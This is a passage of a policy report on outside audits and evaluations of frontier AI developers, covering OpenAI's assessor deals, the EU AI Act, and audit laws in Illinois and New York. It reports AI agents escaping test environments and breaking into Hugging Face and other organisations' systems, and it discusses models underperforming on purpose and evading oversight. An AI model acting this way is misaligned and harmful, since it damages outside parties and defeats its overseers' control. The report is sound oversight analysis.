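| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

These are capable organisations working on serious subjects. One of the most important questions an outsider could ask is whether a company would notice its own model working against it, and OpenAI could have prevented Apollo from studying that question at all. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than independent review, since its main readers are OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

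Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

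A rule like this protects against gossip and misunderstanding, and the right to report a refusal is a safeguard. But the rule works less well for things that employees know and no document records, such as a manager telling staff to drop an awkward test.

Contact with employees is also restricted. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to staff helps outsiders find out what they have overlooked. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,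 that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These terms fall short of METR's October proposals. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, quotes METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR meant this to include training code and the simulated environments a company uses in its research.

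| | What METR proposed in October | What Anthropic gave METR | What OpenAI agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour | Risks, incidents and company practices | For METR, one training run; for the others, separate topics |
| Systems | Code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's | Roughly those of its own risk-assessment teams, with three exclusions | Whatever each agreed assessment needs; no Slack |
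| Staff | Private interviews | Employees encouraged to share information as with colleagues | For Apollo, employees approved in advance |
| Publication | Prompt, with redactions and limits on access disclosed | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Varies; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access despite having much the same kind of secrets to protect, so technical necessity cannot be the whole reason OpenAI did not. OpenAI could fairly reply that it was admitting four organisations at once and that these were first assignments, but Altman's promise was not limited to narrow pilots.

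OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible for Apollo's work on detection and for METR's proposed second assessment, which would cover monitoring. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers were among the sharpest critics. They had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them, saying they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. The three present the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that such a structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni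 says colleagues had no good answer when asked why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment.

The public record does not show whether the dismissals were justified. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak, and dismissed employees have reasons to resent their dismissal. Either way, other employees now know that colleagues lost their jobs over dealings with outside safety researchers. Some will be more careful about what they tell the next outside team, even when the rules allow them to speak.

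### What voluntary review delivered

Companies voluntarily allowed substantial outside review in 2026. Between March and early November, METR published eight reviews, some of them in depth, of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, monitoring systems and risk reports, in addition to the Hugging Face investigation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from redactions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule for this exercise, because nobody had done one like it before.

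The evaluators also published criticism. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected that the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR and gave it much more access five months later. This case suggests that voluntary reviewers can criticize a company, though it does not prove that they can do so without risking their access.

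METR has since assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, a subject that calls for outside-the-box access.

It also helped that the Hugging Face investigators were on site within about two and a half weeks of the attack, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A public inquiry might have had stronger powers, but it would probably have started later.

The developers still controlled the schedule, however, and left evaluators short of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model for biological risks before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators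 often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. These deadlines are tied to product launches, and evaluators cannot postpone them.

Money is less obviously a constraint, at least for METR, which reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR accepts no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but companies do give it access and let it use their models for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The free use was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

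Qualified evaluators are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this kind of work. A law requiring every developer to admit evaluators immediately would run into the same shortage. The shortage has not given evaluators the bargaining power that scarce workers usually have, because a developer can usually release its model without them.

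Legal and political pressure, as well as the market, probably encouraged both companies to accept outside review. OpenAI announced its November programme in the week that California sued it. The state cited the Hugging Face breach and 79 other incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the company as acting under political pressure. Illinois had already passed its audit law, and the White House had obtained a public pledge from six chief executives. American banks signed data-sharing contracts partly because they expected regulation, and AI developers may be accepting outside review for a similar reason. The agreements published so far do not oblige either company to renew them if the threat of law recedes.

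The accord's other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, now have to find their own evaluators. After a meeting with the president's AI task force, the White House announced on 3 December that by the end of the month all six companies would each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The commitments remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

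## The EU AI Act: a duty to evaluate and a regulator's right of access

The companies that signed the White House accord can abandon their promises without breaking a law. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. But the Act doesn't require developers to admit outside evaluators. That commitment appears only in a voluntary code of practice. The Commission is the only outsider with a legal right to examine a model, and it can send experts of its choosing.

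### The duty in the Act and the detail in the Code

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws.

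Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes attacking the models to find their weaknesses and documenting the results. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A company could do all of this with its own staff.

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts say they expected the systemic-risk duties to reach only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

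A company that signs and follows the Code gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

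Under an appendix to the safety chapter, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own, unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer has to run quick benchmarks showing that the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must foresee no new way for the model to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, while a flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor should not. However, the older model need not have had an outside evaluation if it was on the market before the Code appeared.

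The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Before the Code was final, the European think tank interface had proposed that a failed four-week search should be the only exemption. The Code includes a search of that length only as an example. It also does not cover cases where evaluators turn the work down because the company offers poor terms. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies may often be able to use this exception.

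The company chooses its evaluator. It must explain that choice, or justify not using an evaluator, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public gets at most a summary.

After release, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written-out reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its selection criteria. It may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This is the EU AI rule closest to open banking, but the developer decides which applicants meet its criteria, whereas a European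 bank must respond to requests from any licensed app.

### What adequate access could mean

The Code promises outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" for tests before release. They should receive, "as appropriate", the model's word probabilities, its internal activity and a version with few safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

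Charnock and colleagues argued in January 2026 that this wording is too vague for companies to know what to provide or for evaluators to know what to expect. They proposed three access levels (AL), one for each standard in the glossary. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, written-out reasoning, filters that can be switched off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
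| AL2, state of the art | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of safety filters | How the company ran its own tests; at least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, more innovative | All internal activity, retraining towards any goal, direct access to filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

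Suppose a model does badly on questions about making a virus more infectious. At the first level, an evaluator can put the same questions to a version without refusal training and read its reasoning, which helps show whether the model can't answer or won't. At the second, the evaluator can retrain the model on relevant examples to see whether a hidden skill emerges, and can use word probabilities to estimate the model's ability more precisely from fewer attempts. At the third, the evaluator can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, and compare the results with the company's complete records.

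Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide the second level of access, because existing safeguards such as controlled APIs and confidentiality agreements can address most of its security risks. They found no case in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model. But they worked from public documents, so companies may have granted more access than they found.

The paper treats the first level as the minimum that the Code requires for frontier models. In the Code's recitals, however, signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, which suggests that the first level is often too low. On that reading, evaluators of a flagship model with new abilities should usually get second-level access. The paper is also inconsistent about the first level. It describes evaluators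 at that level as having too little time to design their own tests, but gives them 20 business days, which the Code considers enough for most evaluations.

What the Code requires depends partly on what developers already do, because its glossary defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, but in November OpenAI agreed to a four-month assessment by Apollo Research. If regulators come to treat such arrangements as normal, one company's voluntary offer could become the minimum for every company. That would spread good practice, but it might also discourage a cautious company from offering more than its rivals.

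SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, which suggests that the time allowance has had limited effect so far. This doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer. Someone with authority over the company would have to establish whether there was a breach.

### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, a safeguard that OpenAI's outside evaluators lacked.

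*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access through an API or other means, "including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies this access as the most significant part of the power to evaluate.

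The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, later set detailed rules for this access. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can set a deadline and specify how fast the model must respond, so that a developer can't obstruct a test with a slow connection. It can also order the developer to switch off logging that would reveal the test questions, a protection that private evaluators have to negotiate for.

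On paper, this is more access than any developer has publicly agreed to give an outside evaluator. But only the Commission and its appointees can use it, so METR or a university laboratory can't invoke it to examine a model on its own initiative.

The rules on choosing experts may also be hard to apply, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it through agreements with developers. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, staff and resources. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much past cooperation to accept. It can avoid part of the problem by appointing members of its own scientific panel directly.

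The Commission has enforcement powers that private evaluators lack. If an evaluation raises serious concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also lets it require a company to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

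According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing it access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Before any fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's findings, in no more than 50 pages.

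The public may still learn little from these evaluations. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, the Commission must protect business secrets, and the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's results. METR has less access at Anthropic than the Commission can get, but it has a clearer right to publish what it finds.

### Mythos and the escaped agents

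In mid-2026, before these powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had caused widespread concern. Anthropic had restricted it to selected companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the two sides had held "four to five meetings" but had not yet discussed possible access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether the Commission had formally requested access. OpenAI, by contrast, had volunteered access to its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

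Anthropic broke no rule by holding back, since the Commission could not yet compel access. The episode shows how much voluntary access depends on the company. It also shows that evaluators can get access without legal power, since Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers, had already tested Mythos directly.

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter pointed to the British institute as an example for the AI Office. The institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without enough skilled staff, the Commission could obtain a model's weights and learn little from them. It would also have to keep the weights safe. When a journalist asked how the Commission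 would protect any access it received, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

The incidents of last summer gave the Commission a chance to use its new powers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, so the model had access to the real internet. The attacks used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

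Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

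Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had "sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

The voluntary route was much faster. Researchers from METR and Redwood were at OpenAI within weeks of the attack, while the Commission sent its questions nearly three months after the attack and received answers more than four months after it. But the Commission can investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which those researchers did not do, and it can order changes. A regulator could benefit from an early voluntary investigation that preserves the evidence, as long as the regulator is not bound by the scope the company agreed to.

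Politics could affect how far the Commission goes. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States.

### Whether the law covers models in testing

The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market.

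A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This distinction is practical, but the exemption's wording depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a company whose model escapes has hardly done that.

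The Commission has better arguments in other parts of the Act. The duty to reduce systemic risk, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A company can answer that "development" means developing models it later sells. The Commission could also rely on the company's internal use of a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can count as having placed a model on the market by using it in its own system. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission would still have to show that running a model in a hacking test counts as putting it into service.

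OpenAI's position is weakest on the few agents that ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, because the research exemption ends when a company releases a model. But a case limited to those agents would leave out most of what happened.

Signing the Code may also make the exemption harder to rely on. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning of its involvement. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so a court that found the Act inapplicable might give those commitments little legal weight.

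The outcome matters beyond this case because developers test and use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. If the exemption covers all internal testing and use, the Commission can inspect a model only after the company has decided to sell it, when the greatest danger may already have passed or become public. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Commission can act after an escape, but it still won't have a clear right to inspect the test environment beforehand.

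### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU has longer experience of compulsory outside scrutiny under its Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers data for studying systemic risks. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Although the platforms had chosen the auditors, mostly large accounting firms, the auditors reported many failures to comply. But where the law left a term vague, auditors often used the platform's own definition, and some reached no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating. Researchers had a harder time getting data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing their access to public data. Approved researchers could not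 use the Act's procedure for requesting non-public data until October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began.

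## Illinois: a yearly audit required by law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as the EU's largest online platforms already do. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

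### Who is covered, and from when

The Act covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company can't stay under the limit by training in stages. The audit and most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This exempts universities and small start-ups, but it would also exempt a company that had spent billions on a model and not yet earned much from it.

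All the main duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. An Illinois audit will therefore reveal little about bias, privacy or ordinary fraud.

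The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must then register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of its costs. They must publish a report with each new model. They must also send the agency a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of their models, normally every three months, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

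The remaining duties start on 1 January 2028. Each large developer must then publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

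### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish a framework, follow it, report on new models and send the state summaries of internal risks. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering all the developer's obligations under the Act, but incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The auditor will see only the part of a company's incident handling that falls under the commitments in its framework.

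The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the developer has put senior people in charge of the work and given them enough authority to do it.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The Act sets no standard for how good each approach must be.

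Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons by giving the model a 50-question multiple-choice quiz. A score above 95% counts as dangerous, and a vice-president signs off the result. The framework's provision for outside testing is that the company may consult experts where appropriate. The company gives every new model the quiz, files the scores, gets the signature and publishes everything the Act requires. One model scores 90%, which is below the threshold, so the company puts it on sale.

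The auditor would find the scores and the signature and report that the developer had substantially complied, with no material deviations and working controls. The model might still be able to coach a beginner through laboratory steps that no multiple-choice quiz covers, and the report would not have to mention this danger. Even the recommendations the Act asks auditors to make are about how a company can better ensure compliance, not how it can make its models safer.

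Now suppose that a more careful rival promises 20 business days of outside testing before every release, but once allows only 12. Its auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, and the state could seek a fine, even though this company had tested its model far more thoroughly. Because the Act punishes developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, they have a reason to promise less or to be vague. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, finds that several published frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input".

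The careless developer would still face some pressure. Its framework is public, so journalists, customers and rivals can read about the quiz and criticize it. If the company also advertised that its tests had ruled out any help with biological weapons, the auditor would have to consider whether that statement was misleading. Even a demanding framework proves little if readers can't be confident that the company follows it, and the main benefit of the audit is to give them more of that confidence.

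### Access, independence and publication

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act does not mention access to employees, computer systems or the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews or test queries, but the word "materials" gives that claim little support. Documents and logs may be enough to show whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but they are less useful if the company's records are wrong.

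To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the Act names nobody to decide. The auditor's best protection is its duty to describe "the nature of the information reviewed" in the report, where it can also mention what it did not see.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although AI auditing has few standards of its own so far. They must also show competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test by bringing in specialists. Illinois does not license or approve auditors, and the developer chooses and pays its own. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the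 result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this covers a consultancy that sells services built on the developer's models.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the state attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material.

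The developer makes these redactions itself, and the Act gives the state oddly little power to see the redacted text. The agency and the attorney general can ask for the report, but only "with redactions". Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one.

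The agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration. Only the attorney general can seek larger penalties, by suing. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be about $15 million. Public notice of a broken promise probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

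### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Most of the Illinois Act copies two earlier laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use much the same definitions and thresholds. Each requires developers to publish a framework, issue a report with each new model, and give notice of serious incidents. The deadline for that notice is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

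Neither California nor New York requires an audit. Their frameworks must describe how a developer uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company describes this commitment for itself. New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but only if someone discovers the breach, perhaps a whistleblower or an investigator who already has a reason to look. Illinois's audit requirement, which Cooley calls a move "from transparency to verification", applies every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

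New York nearly made that change first. The legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a similar audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation. Industry heavily influenced those negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would restore the requirement under the name third-party verification. The New York State Assembly (2026) received an identical bill in late July.

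The New York bills would correct several weaknesses of the Illinois audit:

- The verifier would report where a framework needs more clarity or detail, and whether the developer's redactions were lawful.
- The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.
- Officials could inspect the full report without redactions.
- The state would set a minimum level of access by regulation, and from 2029 developers could hire only verifiers that the state had accredited.

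In the imagined quiz example, a New York verifier could object that "where appropriate" is too vague to check, but it would not have to say whether a quiz is an adequate test for a dangerous skill. Both bills went to committee. If they do not pass by the end of the year, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Objections from industry and the White House

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak because the audits start almost 18 months after the signing and the law will create demand for auditors.

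The Illinois audit checks a company against its own framework, so the lack of safety standards matters less than the trade groups suggest. The lack of auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. Evaluators such as METR already struggle to hire.

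The EU's code of practice excuses a company that searches for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that cannot find a good auditor by 2028 has a reason to hire a poor one. But few companies are large enough to need an audit, and much of the work is checking records, which accountants do well. A team of accountants and safety specialists could probably do the audit. The shortage of good auditors is a better reason for the state to publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves, as the NYU centre suggests, than to delay the requirement.

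The trade groups also object to a patchwork of state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a law that applies to a handful of developers. Latham & Watkins expect that, apart from the audit, the programmes those developers built for California and New York will need only modest adjustments in Illinois.

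The White House has opposed state regulation of AI developers more broadly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". In February 2026 the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

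These measures can discourage legislators, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and xAI's suits against it. That left the legal question open. The administration also seems to object more to who orders an audit than to the audit itself, since in September the president and six companies signed a pledge that includes outside audits.

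### The FRONTIER Act

A more serious threat to the Illinois audit is a bill in Congress that would replace it with a stronger one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

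| | Illinois audit | New York bills | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Same as Illinois | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with Section 10? | Did it follow its framework, and is the framework clear enough to check? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
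| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, with a minimum set by regulation | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
| Approval of auditors | None | State accreditation from 2029 | None | Federal licence |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

The federal tests count spending as well as revenue, so they would cover a company that had spent billions on a model but earned too little for the Illinois law to apply.

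The imagined developer with the quiz would find this bill harder to comply with. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and it might not accept a quiz as the only test. If the company were large enough, a licensed verifier would also have to judge whether its precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, precautions meet this standard if they are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

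No agreed method exists for making that calculation. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of a mass-casualty attack. Under the bill, the department must approve each verifier's methods in advance and revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out not to meet the standard. Two competent verifiers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

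The verifier would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days. Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day.

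The federal bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly, covering any loss of control of a model. In Illinois, a company has to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the incident qualifies in another way, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the danger. The federal bill would probably have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, but the Illinois Act might not have.

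### The override of state law

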